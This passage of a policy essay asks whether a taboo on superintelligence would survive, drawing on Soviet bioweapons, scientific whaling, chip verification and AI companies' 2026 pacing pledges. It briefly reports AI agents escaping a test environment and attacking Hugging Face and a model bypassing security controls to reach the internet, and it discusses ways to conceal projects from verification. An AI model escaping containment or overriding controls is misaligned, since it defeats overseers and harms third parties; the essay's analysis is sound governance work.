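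If the allegations are true, Russia has done much the same as Syria, using chemicals that have civilian purposes as weapons and denying it. This doesn't show that Russia learned from Syria, since irritant gas is obviously useful in trench warfare and Russia might have used it anyway.

| | American torture | Syrian chemical attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Who broke the norm | The most powerful state, with active help from forty governments | A weak state with a powerful protector |
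| Threat | Fear of more attacks like those of 2001 | Rebels who might overthrow the government |
| Public position | The methods were not torture | The attacks did not happen, or others carried them out |
| Punishment | Foreign court cases and loss of cooperation; no prosecutions of officials who approved the methods | Missile strikes, sanctions and the loss of its vote in the OPCW |
| Imitation | More torture in undemocratic partner countries, but no worldwide rise | Islamic State also used gas; Russia stands accused in Ukraine |

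The United States, the stronger state, was punished less than Syria, as a realist would expect. No country bombs the United States for violating a treaty, and its own government chose not to prosecute. But the United States also reversed its policy, while Syria did not. American courts, journalists and legislators could expose and restrain their government, whereas Assad faced no such opposition and could rely on Russia's veto. This fits Schmidt and Sikkink's finding about enforcement better than it fits a theory based on power alone. It also suggests that a taboo on superintelligence would recover more easily after an American breach than after a Chinese one.

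### Which failure the realist prediction needs

Percy and Sandholtz (2022) argue in *Why norms rarely die* that scholars have repeatedly declared norms dead when they were only changing, including the norms against torture and unrestricted submarine warfare. They think compliance is a poor measure of a norm's strength, because a norm can survive many violations and recover years later. In their account, norms last because they belong to larger structures of rules. Challenged norms are usually modified or replaced, or they become obsolete when the activity they govern loses importance.

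They set a high bar by counting a norm as dead only when it has ceased "to exist in any form". By that definition, a norm that nobody obeyed could stay alive for decades if governments still paid it lip service. Their explanation also gives little encouragement to campaigners against superintelligence. The ban on torture is connected to the laws of war, human rights treaties and ordinary criminal codes, so a lawyer who challenges it under one of these still has to deal with the others. A ban on building an AI system would at first have few such connections.

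Panke and Petersohn are less optimistic about norms in general. They find that when the challengers are stronger than the defenders, a precise norm disappears if its wider context changes, because nobody can reinterpret it to fit. A vague norm in a stable environment is more likely to survive. The definition of torture left room to argue about how much pain counts as severe, and the Bush administration's lawyers used that room instead of renouncing the ban. The context of a taboo on superintelligence is changing fast and its likely challengers are very strong, so governments might abandon a precise taboo altogether, while developers could argue their way around a vague one.

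The realist prediction about superintelligence would come true if one government or company able to finish the project breached the norm, even if the norm survived. The resilience that Percy and Sandholtz describe is valuable where violations come one at a time. Exposure of the CIA's prisons came too late for 39 people but probably protected others, and a ban on gas is still worth having after 336 attacks. If the first superintelligence gave its owner a decisive strategic advantage, or escaped the owner's control, a norm that recovered ten years later would be useless.

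A single breach does not support the stronger realist claim that norms have no effect of their own. If they had none, the CIA should have been able to run its prisons openly and keep its foreign partners, but it lost one host country after another. A superintelligence project that depended on foreign chips, engineers or data centres could lose them in the same way. But the CIA had held 117 prisoners by the time its programme became untenable, and a developer might finish before its own project reached that point.

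The erosion of a taboo matters mostly before the decisive breach. In 2002, US government lawyers had to argue around a torture ban that their own government had helped to draft, and this left a written record that others later used against them. If officials and engineers had already spent years hearing that a taboo on superintelligence had sensible exceptions, a government that wanted to build it would hardly need a written legal justification.

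## Forbidden programmes run in secret, and whether superintelligence could be one

The CIA hid its prisons because torture was illegal and shameful. Some critics expect that governments would hide work on superintelligence for the same reasons if a taboo took hold. Chesterman (2026) warns in *From Slaves to Synths?* that prohibition alone seldom stops a technology from spreading and may drive it "underground or offshore".

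The argument is that a taboo would stop companies, because they have customers, shareholders and staff to lose, but a government that still wanted superintelligence, or feared that a rival was building it, would continue in secret. Few outsiders could then check whether the work was safe, and the people in charge would mostly be soldiers and intelligence officers, who would want a weapon. The argument fails if governments do not want the technology or cannot hide the work. It also fails if they would have classified the work anyway, because the taboo would not have caused the secrecy.

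Chesterman counts biological weapons among the technologies the world has managed to draw a red line around. Critics of a ban on superintelligence can use the same example, because the Soviet Union greatly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the treaty that outlawed it.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced offensive biological weapons and ordered the destruction of American stocks. The Biological Weapons Convention, which followed, bans developing, producing and stockpiling the weapons, whereas the Geneva Protocol had covered only their use. According to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, Nixon signed the convention on 10 April 1972 and it took effect on 26 March 1975. The Soviet Union also signed in 1972. The convention did not provide for inspectors. A state that suspected a breach could complain to the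 United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

In April 1974 the Soviet government created Biopreparat, nominally a civilian agency for biotechnology and medicines. According to *Nuclear blindness*, by Christopher Davis, who had worked on the subject for British defence intelligence, its main purpose was to hide weapons work that only the Ministry of Defence had done before. The ministry also kept its own laboratories running. Biopreparat employed 30,000 to 40,000 people, and the military sites probably another 15,000. Davis estimates that Biopreparat cost at least 1.5 billion roubles in its first fifteen years, which was cheap compared with nuclear weapons. At least nine sites could each produce hundreds of tons of agents such as anthrax, plague and smallpox. Scientists also genetically engineered bacteria to resist antibiotics.

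In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk, 850 miles east of Moscow. At least 68 people died, according to the National Security Archive. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, which was plausible because anthrax infects livestock. According to the Los Angeles Times (1992), American intelligence analysts concluded in 1980 that weapons research had caused the outbreak, but some allies and independent experts thought their evidence was thin. The argument was still going on in April 1988, when the National Academy of Sciences in Washington held a public meeting on the outbreak. Einsel (1988), in *Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak*, told the CIA's deputy director that Johns Hopkins and Harvard planned their own meetings.

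Outsiders learned the scale of the programme from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, fled to Britain in 1989 and revealed that the programme was ten times larger than Western governments had suspected. Kanatjan Alibekov, the agency's second in command, confirmed this after reaching the United States in 1992. Documents that Hoffman (2010) disclosed show Soviet leaders debating the cover-up while Britain and the United States protested. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that military researchers trying to make a germ weapon had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. He had been the Communist Party's chief there at the time. Russian and American researchers later used health records and two years of interviews with survivors to trace the spores to the military site, according to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*.

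Other governments therefore had a strong clue seven years after the Soviet Union signed the convention. They needed another ten years to learn how large the programme was, and three more to get an admission.

### What the convention caused

The Soviet army had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, so the convention did not cause the programme. The concealment also began before the convention. In the 1950s, under Nikita Khrushchev, the government was already building reserve weapons capacity inside new civilian factories. Secrecy was normal in this field, and the American programme had also been secret when it was still legal.

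The convention probably did affect the form the secrecy took. Once possession was illegal, a large military complex for growing germs became hard to explain, and a civilian agency made the new laboratories look innocent. The timing fits, because the government founded the agency, Biopreparat, two years after signing. But Western scientists were inventing genetic engineering in the same years, and leading Soviet biologists used the prospect of new weapons to win money for a neglected field. Alibekov also said that he and his colleagues did not believe the Americans had really stopped. Either could have made the programme grow even without a treaty.

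The convention may also have made cheating more rewarding, because the United States had destroyed its biological weapons and a hidden Soviet arsenal would have had no American equivalent. However, Nixon gave them up more than two years before the convention existed, partly because his advisers thought biological weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal.

The strongest argument that a ban could backfire is that secret programmes escape scrutiny. Doctors in Sverdlovsk did not know at first what they were treating, and the KGB later took away patients' records. An open laboratory could have had the same accident, but a prompt warning would have let doctors give antibiotics sooner. But the laboratory had been secret long before 1972, so we cannot blame the convention for those deaths.

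A fair judgment of the Biological Weapons Convention also has to include the countries that obeyed it. Britain and the United States did not go back to making biological weapons, and the convention made it harder for a later government to do so. Nobody knows how many other states would have built them if the weapons had stayed legal.

Biopreparat's civilian side was partly real. According to *The History of Anthrax Weaponization in the Soviet Union*, the agency laid the foundation for Russia's largest producer of pharmaceuticals. An inspector who visited some of its buildings would have found genuine medical research.

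### German rearmament

The Treaty of Versailles of 1919 limited the German army to 100,000 men and forbade it tanks, military aircraft and poison gas. Germany kept submarine designers at work in the Netherlands, trained pilots at Lipetsk from 1925, and later trained tank crews near Kazan, both deep inside the Soviet Union. Germany had built and used all these weapons openly until 1918, so in this case the ban clearly caused the secrecy but not the desire for the weapons.

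The ban also kept the programme small. The school at Lipetsk trained only around 120 fighter pilots in eight years. Rearmament sped up under Hitler, who made it public in March 1935 by announcing an air force and conscription.

Germany did not keep the secret well. Allied inspectors worked in the country until early 1927 and reported many violations. In December 1926 the Manchester Guardian exposed the cooperation with the Soviet army, Philipp Scheidemann denounced it in the German parliament, and the government fell. The exposure changed little, because by then Britain and France cared more about good relations with Germany than about enforcing the treaty. The flying school stayed open until 1933.

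About a hundred pilots could not threaten France, but a superintelligence project of modest size might be much more dangerous. The comparison therefore depends on how small such a project could be.

### What an AI project would have to hide

Katzke and Futerman think keeping a superintelligence project secret is "likely impossible given the scale required". A government would have to build enormous data centres, which rivals could see from satellites. Rivals could also find clues in the project's electricity use, its purchases and the movements of researchers. Katzke and Futerman note that even the Manhattan Project, the wartime American effort to build the atomic bomb, leaked to the Soviet Union.

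Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, agree that outsiders can find most of the largest sites if nobody is trying to conceal them. They also point out that the supply of chips depends on a few companies. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and three companies make the fast memory those processors need. The research organisation Epoch AI has traced about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Biopreparat faced no comparable bottleneck because its scientists could grow their raw material.

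AI engineers are also freer to speak out than Biopreparat's scientists were. Those scientists worked for a state that controlled foreign travel, and the agency was fifteen years old when Pasechnik defected. Most AI engineers work for companies, and they can resign and talk. According to Common Dreams (2026), the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon did so in September 2026, saying that AI companies were gambling with everyone's lives.

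AI accidents also come out sooner. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face described the attack that month, and OpenAI published its account on 26 August. Both accounts were public within seven weeks, whereas the Soviet and Russian authorities took thirteen years to tell the truth about Sverdlovsk. Disclosure was more likely because the victim was another company with no reason to keep quiet. A classified project might keep a similar accident secret if the damage stayed inside the government.

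But better algorithms steadily reduce the computing power needed for a given capability. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: watching known sites, tracking new chips, and finding hidden sites. They conclude that finding hidden sites would fail first as projects shrink, because a small data centre looks much like any other commercial building. If governments tracked every new chip from the start of an agreement, they would only have to search for chips made earlier, which is a reason to start tracking before the stock of unrecorded chips grows. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only technical feasibility, not how China and the United States would check each other's enforcement.

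A government may not need to hide the building. People in Sverdlovsk knew there was a military compound in their city, but not what it made. Satellite photographs of a data centre likewise don't show which system its chips are training. A government could classify part of a company's work, require its engineers to hold security clearances and prosecute those who talked. American law already lets officials put secrecy orders on patent applications. ControlAI's draft bill would make a secret British state project a crime, but prosecutors would have to learn about the project before they could bring a case.

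Katzke and Futerman are therefore probably right that a large project's existence would be hard to hide, at least for now. Its purpose would be easier to hide, because companies also build very large data centres for commercial AI. Rival governments would probably suspect a breach without being able to prove it, as the American analysts did in 1980.

### Verifying what the chips compute

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) examine whether states could prove to each other that they were keeping such agreements. They judge that nobody can verify rules about data-centre computing today, but that governments could after about five years of serious effort.

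The difficulty is to show what a computer did without giving away military or commercial secrets. Harack and colleagues propose a method with several steps:

1. Both sides inspect the data centre and then monitor its hardware continuously, so that neither can tamper with it.
2. While the chips work, the hardware produces a cryptographic commitment, a short string that is tied to particular data but doesn't reveal them.
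3. The owner later sends the data to a neutral data centre that both sides built and secured together. If the data match the commitment, they are the data that the chips really used.
4. Programs in the neutral centre check the data against the agreed rules. The other side learns only the result.

Some AI chips can already produce suitable commitments. For the rest, engineers could add separate equipment to the network that connects the chips. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design and install it after several months of focused work, whereas redesigned chips would take years to become a meaningful share of all AI chips. Neither approach has yet worked at the scale a treaty would require. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) identifies more than twenty possible mechanisms and lists unsolved research problems. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI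 Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue that physical inspections could often substitute for tools that do not exist yet.

Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that training can be spread over many small sites and that algorithms will improve quickly. Their optimism is more persuasive because it doesn't depend on every project being huge. But their method checks chips that a government has declared. To find undeclared chips, they rely on satellites and spies, and smaller projects are harder to detect. They also say that nothing will happen without political will. In *AI Verification*, an article for Lawfare, Harack (2026) still described these tools as ones that could make agreements credible, not ones that governments had built.

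The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspection system, and designing one would have been difficult because a laboratory could switch between vaccines and weapons. If governments banned superintelligence without inspections, the Soviet case suggests that a determined state could cheat for many years.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Rivals might also stop a forbidden project by force. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI.

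Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state building superintelligence endangers its rivals whether or not it keeps control of the system, so the rivals have good reason to disable the project before it is finished. The rivals might begin with espionage and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres. A government that expects this has little reason to try for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues think that AI powers are already close to this situation. Governments in it would hold back out of fear alone, without any moral belief that building superintelligence is wrong.

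The threat of sabotage gives some governments a reason to hide their AI projects and others a reason to disclose them. A government seeking dominance wants either to keep its project secret until rivals are too late to stop it or to protect the site so well that they cannot damage it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect neither plan to work. They say satellites would easily spot a large government project. They also say that protecting one underground would add years to construction and push the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and that rivals could attack before it was complete. A government that only provides ordinary AI services wants rivals to know this so that they don't attack it by mistake. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect the threat to make states more willing to accept inspections.

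This works only if inspectors can tell the two kinds of project apart. Otherwise a government seeking dominance could also admit inspectors and present its data centre as a commercial one, much as Biopreparat could point to its medicines. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary moratorium partly because nobody could verify it. But a government would need much the same information to decide whether to sabotage a data centre as to decide whether to accuse a rival of breaking a treaty.

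Nuclear deterrence concerns an attack that everyone would notice, whereas under MAIM a government would have to act before the danger appeared, based on an intelligence estimate. American analysts were right about Sverdlovsk but could not convince their allies. In 2003 the American and British governments were wrong about Iraq and invaded it over weapons it no longer had. A similar mistake about a data centre could start a war between nuclear powers.

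A taboo could make such mistakes less likely by giving governments a shared idea of which projects are unacceptable. It would also make secrecy riskier for a state that tried it, because rivals would interpret any large, unexplained data centre as a breach.

### State programmes without a taboo

In November 2024, eleven months before the Statement on Superintelligence, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Katzke and Futerman observed a month later that the idea had not yet had much influence on policy.

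A year after the recommendation, President Trump signed Executive Order 14363, which set up the Genesis Mission. According to an opinion piece in Common Dreams hostile to his AI policy, the order describes a race for global technological dominance and a task as urgent and ambitious as the Manhattan Project. The order directs the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for research with AI. The mission is far from what the commission wanted, since its stated aim is scientific discovery and the government announced it publicly. But the department oversees the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, so it knows how to run secret research on a large scale.

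The government has also said publicly in 2026 that it wants to win the race. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down. Asked about this the next day, Trump replied, "Whoever wins AI wins." A day later he said the only control AI needed was a strong, smart president. His vice president, JD Vance, called the companies' requests for regulation a Trojan horse.

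These steps show that rivalry with China was drawing the American government into AI before there was any stigma to avoid. They do not amount to a secret superintelligence project, though one might exist without appearing in the public record. If Washington classified an advanced AI project next year, critics of a taboo would have to explain why rivalry was not a sufficient reason.

A ban could still make secrecy worse by shutting down the commercial projects that outsiders can now observe. In the same essay, Amodei promised independent auditors permanent access to Anthropic's systems, comparable to that of its own employees, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with him. A government that took over such work for military purposes could end the auditors' access.

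## Endorsing restraint while building: hypocrisy and renaming

A government could try to evade a taboo by hiding its work, or by praising restraint in public while it keeps building. Critics say AI companies already do the latter, and they call it hypocrisy. In September 2026 Amodei and Altman both called for slower development, but both their companies still intend to build more capable systems. Scholars of organizations use "hypocrisy" in a narrower sense that carries less blame.

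### Organized hypocrisy

Most organizations need support from outside groups whose demands often conflict. Brunsson (1986), in *Organizing for Inconsistencies*, argues that an organization can satisfy these groups with different outputs, using talk to please one, decisions to please another and products to please a third.

One of his examples is a city government that could afford only one large project. Before an election, its leading politicians put a school at the top of a list of 44 investments and campaigned on building it as soon as possible. A few weeks after the election, they ranked it next to last, and the following year the city built a new town hall instead.

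An organization can be hypocritical in Brunsson's sense without anyone lying, because different departments may do the talking, deciding and producing, and each can be consistent. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) thinks that Anthropic's leaders "aren't faking" their fears about AI. The article also reports the view of Liron Shapira, a commentator who agrees that the staff are sincere but calls the company's mission hypocritical, and both judgments can be right if hypocrisy is understood in Brunsson's sense.

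The political scientist Stephen Krasner applied the idea to states and the norm of sovereignty, which includes the rule that outsiders should have no authority inside a state's borders. In *Rethinking the sovereign state model*, Krasner (2001) argues that every major peace treaty since 1648 has violated the model in some way, yet governments still profess it. In his view, the gap exists because governments endorse conflicting norms, such as human rights and non-intervention, and because they usually put power and interest ahead of what they consider proper.

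Hypocrisy is also narrower than failure to comply, because a government that breaks a rule is hypocritical only if it still claims to support the rule. A government may break a rule because it lacks the money or skill to obey, or it may reject the rule openly.

### Scientific whaling

A government can also endorse a rule but claim that its own conduct isn't covered, as the CIA did with "enhanced interrogation". Japan's whaling shows how long this can work. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling from 1986. Norway and Iceland objected, so the moratorium does not bind them (Payne 2014, *Australia v. Japan*). Japan objected too, but withdrew its objection under American pressure. In 1987 it began an Antarctic hunt that it described as research.

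The whaling convention made this possible. Under Article VIII, a government can permit its own citizens to kill whales for scientific research and set the number and conditions itself (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2014). The convention also requires permit holders to process the carcasses, so Japan could legally sell the meat. Its second Antarctic programme, JARPA II, began in 2005 with a yearly target of about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks.

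Australia sued Japan at the International Court of Justice in 2010. The judgment, *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), notes that the convention does not define "scientific research", and the judges declined to define it themselves. They asked instead whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated aims, so they did not have to decide whether Japanese officials were sincere.

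According to IBTimes UK's *ICJ Orders Japan to Halt Antarctic Whaling Program Jarpa II*, the Court accepted that the activities were broadly scientific, but found that the evidence did not show that their design was reasonable. The judges examined how Japan had chosen its sample sizes, what it had published and whether it had seriously considered nonlethal methods. Australian Antarctic Program's *The laws of whaling* lists some of these, including satellite tags, tissue samples and sound recordings. Japan's actual catch also weakened its case. Japan killed only 103 minke whales in the 2012–13 season, and if that was enough for the research, the target of 850 was too high. By the time of the judgment, JARPA II had killed about 3,600 minke whales.

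The UK Human Rights Blog's *International Court of Justice orders Japan to suspend its Antarctic whaling program* (2014) reports that twelve of the sixteen judges ruled against Japan, which said it would comply. The research label had protected the Antarctic hunt for 27 years before the court rejected it. Japan cancelled the next season's Antarctic catch, but in late 2015 it began a new research hunt there with a target of 333 minke whales. It had already withdrawn disputes about marine life from the Court's jurisdiction. In 2019 Japan left the commission, ended its Antarctic hunt and resumed openly commercial whaling in its own waters.

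India used a similar label in May 1974, when it tested a nuclear device and called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". It had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the plutonium came from a reactor that it had promised Canada to use only for peaceful purposes. The label had some basis, since the United States and the Soviet Union had themselves promoted nuclear explosives for digging canals and mines. In 1997 Raja Ramanna, who had led the project, said that the device was a bomb. India's label was harder to check than Japan's, because judges could compare Japan's catch with its research plan, while a nuclear explosive built for digging would also work as a weapon.

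### What AI companies promised and did

By 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies had signed a public statement on pacing AI, according to a copy of the list, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Of these, 267 withheld their names. The companies kept building AI, though the employees who signed were not always the ones building it.

Leaders soon said much the same. On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) cited AI's increasing role in building its successors and an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as reasons for slowing down. The same day, Altman said OpenAI would delay going public until 2027 because of safety concerns, according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026).

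Ten days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critic's blog post on Tech Trenches, points out that the company released two more models on 9 November and listed its shares on 19 November. The September release is weak evidence of hypocrisy because the model must have been nearly finished when Amodei wrote. He had also said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", so none of these releases broke a promise.

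Both companies did hold back some work. In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that an internal model had bypassed security controls and reached the internet without permission. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January at the earliest, to improve security and alignment (making the model behave as its developers intend). Dozens of engineers had already moved from improving the models' capabilities to safety and security work, and more than a hundred others were to follow, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller research projects continued.

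Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check either the original date or the new one. But in its share prospectus of 26 October, the company had already told investors about a delay of more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so even this critic believes there was some delay. The cost of the delay is harder to estimate. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day the news broke, but index funds had to buy them that day anyway.

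The promise of access for outside evaluators has gone less well. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, credits the companies with letting evaluators in but says they have not given them the full access an employee has, partly to protect trade secrets. This is a clearer gap between talk and action than the releases, because Anthropic had made a definite commitment on access.

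However, neither company is being hypocritical about a taboo, because neither has endorsed one. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also published on 30 November, says it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Both support building carefully, a position that competes with prohibition for the support of worried voters. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants an immediate pause in AI research and development, followed by a serious attempt to negotiate a slowdown with China, which is much closer to what campaigners ask for.

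The companies' strongest promises are conditional. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. In December 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, said the company would not continue developing a system that might escape control, according to CNews' *Microsoft пообещала прекратить разработку сверхинтеллекта, если он станет угрозой для человечества* (2025). Such promises require nothing until the condition is met, and the company decides whether it has been. A company can also drop a promise before it has to keep it, as Anthropic did with its earlier pledge to pause.

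### What governments promised

Governments have promised even less. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with no legal force. It covers internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by company boards. Four days earlier, after Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the American government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue with China.

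Neither arrangement commits a government to stop building, so aiming to lead contradicts neither. That aim is well documented. Trump's remark that whoever wins AI wins came less than three weeks before the accord. In March 2025 his energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the global AI race the "new Manhattan Project", according to Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against ‘Manhattan Project’ race for AI superintelligence* (2025). In 2017 China's government set a goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

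Krasner's theory predicts that if both governments signed a ban, they would be tempted to endorse it abroad while serving security and business interests at home. That has not happened yet, because their public commitments are too weak to break.

### Labels for superintelligence

Japan's evasion relied on an exception in the rule. A builder of superintelligence could also try to stay outside the definition, and several companies already attach qualifiers to the word "superintelligence".

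Mark Zuckerberg announced in July 2025 that Meta would bring "personal superintelligence" to everyone, which he contrasted with using superintelligence centrally to automate all valuable work. The label describes who would control the system and what they would use it for, but it doesn't limit what the system can do, so a ban based on performance would cover it. Meta could more easily argue that the British bill does not apply, because the bill defines superintelligence by its capacity to damage national security. The company could say that an assistant helping one person write or shop poses no such threat, although the same model might if it had different instructions and many copies worked together.

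In November 2025, Suleyman presented Microsoft's "humanist superintelligence" as different in design, with limited autonomy and a focus on particular problems, for example in medicine. A system that diagnosed disease better than any doctor but could do little else would fall outside a performance-based ban, because it would not outperform people at most cognitive tasks. Campaigners would have little reason to object to it. But in a December interview reported by CNews, Suleyman said Microsoft could now pursue methods that might surpass human performance at all tasks. A system that did so would be a superintelligence whatever Microsoft called it. Inspectors would need to know whether a model lacked the dangerous skills or was a general model that Microsoft had restricted, because Microsoft could later remove the restrictions.

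OpenAI proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, with tests of safeguards at successive thresholds. This would allow superintelligence up to a limit that could be raised. OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. Developers could evade even a numerical threshold like this, because they can teach a model new skills after its initial training without improving its perplexity. OpenAI would also use other evaluations, which would have to detect that kind of progress.

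Altman posted that society must soon decide "how much smarter than people we are comfortable with AI becoming" and called this a very deep question, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Brunsson observed that organizations facing conflicting demands are drawn to problems without solutions, because they can discuss them endlessly and nobody can insist on an answer. OpenAI has at least proposed a measure and published its own figures.

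The United States announced its dialogue with China as the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to the term, but China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference matters little while officials only talk, but the wording of a treaty would determine which projects it covered. The American usage could also make a taboo harder to establish. If the White House uses "super intelligence" for an industry it wants to lead, the term may come to suggest national success more than danger.

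The closest parallel to scientific whaling is an exemption for safety research. Anthropic will not use a model that advances the frontier to improve its successors for the first 14 days after training, but research on safety, security and alignment can go ahead. The company decides which research qualifies, as each government did under Article VIII. A regulator could adapt the Court's test by asking whether the computing power fits the stated purpose, whether a smaller model would do, and what the researchers have published. If a project used the company's best model for months and produced no safety findings, the regulator could reject the safety label without proving bad faith.

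### When hypocrisy helps a norm

La Rochefoucauld called hypocrisy the tribute that vice pays to virtue. The philosopher Jon Elster explained how it can change behaviour, an effect he called the "civilizing force of hypocrisy". People who argue in public have to present selfish proposals as serving the common good. If the argument fits the speaker's interest too neatly, nobody believes it, so the speaker has to concede something. A speaker who drops a principle as soon as it becomes inconvenient looks like a fraud.

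In his 2001 study of the European Union's eastward expansion, Frank Schimmelfennig called a related process rhetorical entrapment. For decades, member governments had said that Europe's democracies belonged together. In the 1990s, several of them had material reasons to keep poorer countries out, including competition for farm and regional subsidies. The candidates and their supporters quoted the members' promises back to them. Opponents could not openly reject the candidates without discrediting themselves, and eight formerly communist countries joined in 2004.

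Entrapment works when a government or company has made a definite promise, others can see whether it keeps it, and it needs the approval of the people watching. Breaking the promise must also hurt it more than keeping it would. Japan met the first three conditions for a time. It had claimed to be doing science, so it had to defend the science in court, and it obeyed when it lost. But leaving the commission would do Japan little enough harm that it eventually left.

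AI companies need investors, customers and above all engineers. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic over other companies, he asks them to tell those companies which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says the rivals then take more interest in those practices. thezvi suspects that some applicants praise the practices just to get the job, but thinks the effects are usually good. If so, even insincere praise is putting pressure on rivals.

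Anthropic's September essay may have put some pressure on the company to act, since it would have looked foolish if it had told the whole industry to slow down and then changed nothing itself. But the prospectus explained the delay as protection against theft of the model, which Anthropic had reason to want anyway, so the timing doesn't establish whether the essay contributed to the delay.

Embedded evaluators could strengthen entrapment. Amodei's plan would let them publish their findings, with limited exceptions for confidentiality and security, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. Critics could then compare a company's promises with evidence the company did not write.

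## Research under restriction: gain-of-function and embryo studies

Researchers sometimes do more than a norm requires and give up permitted work to avoid trouble. Critics of a taboo on superintelligence fear that this would happen to AI safety research. The best evidence comes from biology, where American governments have restricted experiments that many people consider wrong or too dangerous.

A restriction is supposed to stop the work it forbids, but it may also discourage related work that is still allowed, or push work to countries with looser rules. Supporters will count stopping the forbidden work as a success. They and their critics disagree most about this when the forbidden work was itself meant to protect people.

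### The pause on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function experiments give a virus or microbe new or stronger abilities. The contested experiments may make it spread more easily or cause worse disease. Virologists do this work to learn which mutations to watch for in nature, while critics fear that an altered virus could escape and start a pandemic.

On 17 October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the American government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS (Middle East respiratory syndrome), more harmful or transmissible in mammals. It also halted current work under contract and asked researchers with grants to stop voluntarily, according to the health department (HHS) in *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014). The National Institutes of Health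 (NIH) initially identified 18 projects that might be affected.

Some of those researchers were adapting the MERS virus to make mice ill, because they had no rodent for testing drugs and vaccines. They argued that the changes would make the virus worse for mice but probably not for people. This argument persuaded Thomas Inglesby, a prominent critic of earlier bird flu experiments. KASU's *NIH Allows Restart Of MERS Research That Had Been Questioned* (2014) reported that the NIH exempted all five MERS mouse studies and two flu studies in December 2014. The formal rule allowed exemptions only if the head of the funding agency found the research urgently necessary for public health or national security.

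The Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier, whose American-funded work on bird flu had started much of the controversy, did not apply for an exemption. He asked the government to define the experiments of concern more clearly so that he could carry on with the rest.

The pause ended on 19 December 2017. Officials had expected the review to take one year, but it had lasted more than three. By then, the NIH's director, Francis Collins, said that 21 projects had been paused and that 10 had received funding through exemptions, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. Under the new rules, a federal panel would review proposals for such research, and applicants would have to show that no safer method could answer their research question equally well.

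Scientists disagree about whether the pause damaged surveillance and vaccine work. The government meant surveillance to continue, and researchers could still collect and test natural viruses unless they expected the tests to make the viruses more dangerous. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who favoured tighter rules, said the altered viruses had "done almost nothing to improve our preparedness for pandemic". Collins called the experiments important for developing countermeasures, and Fouchier said they could show how bird flu might begin to spread between people.

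The pause interrupted vaccine work in the MERS studies, but only for about two months. The harm from pausing the 11 projects without exemptions depends on whether Collins or Lipsitch is right about the research's value, and counting lost papers would not settle that.

### The order of May 2025

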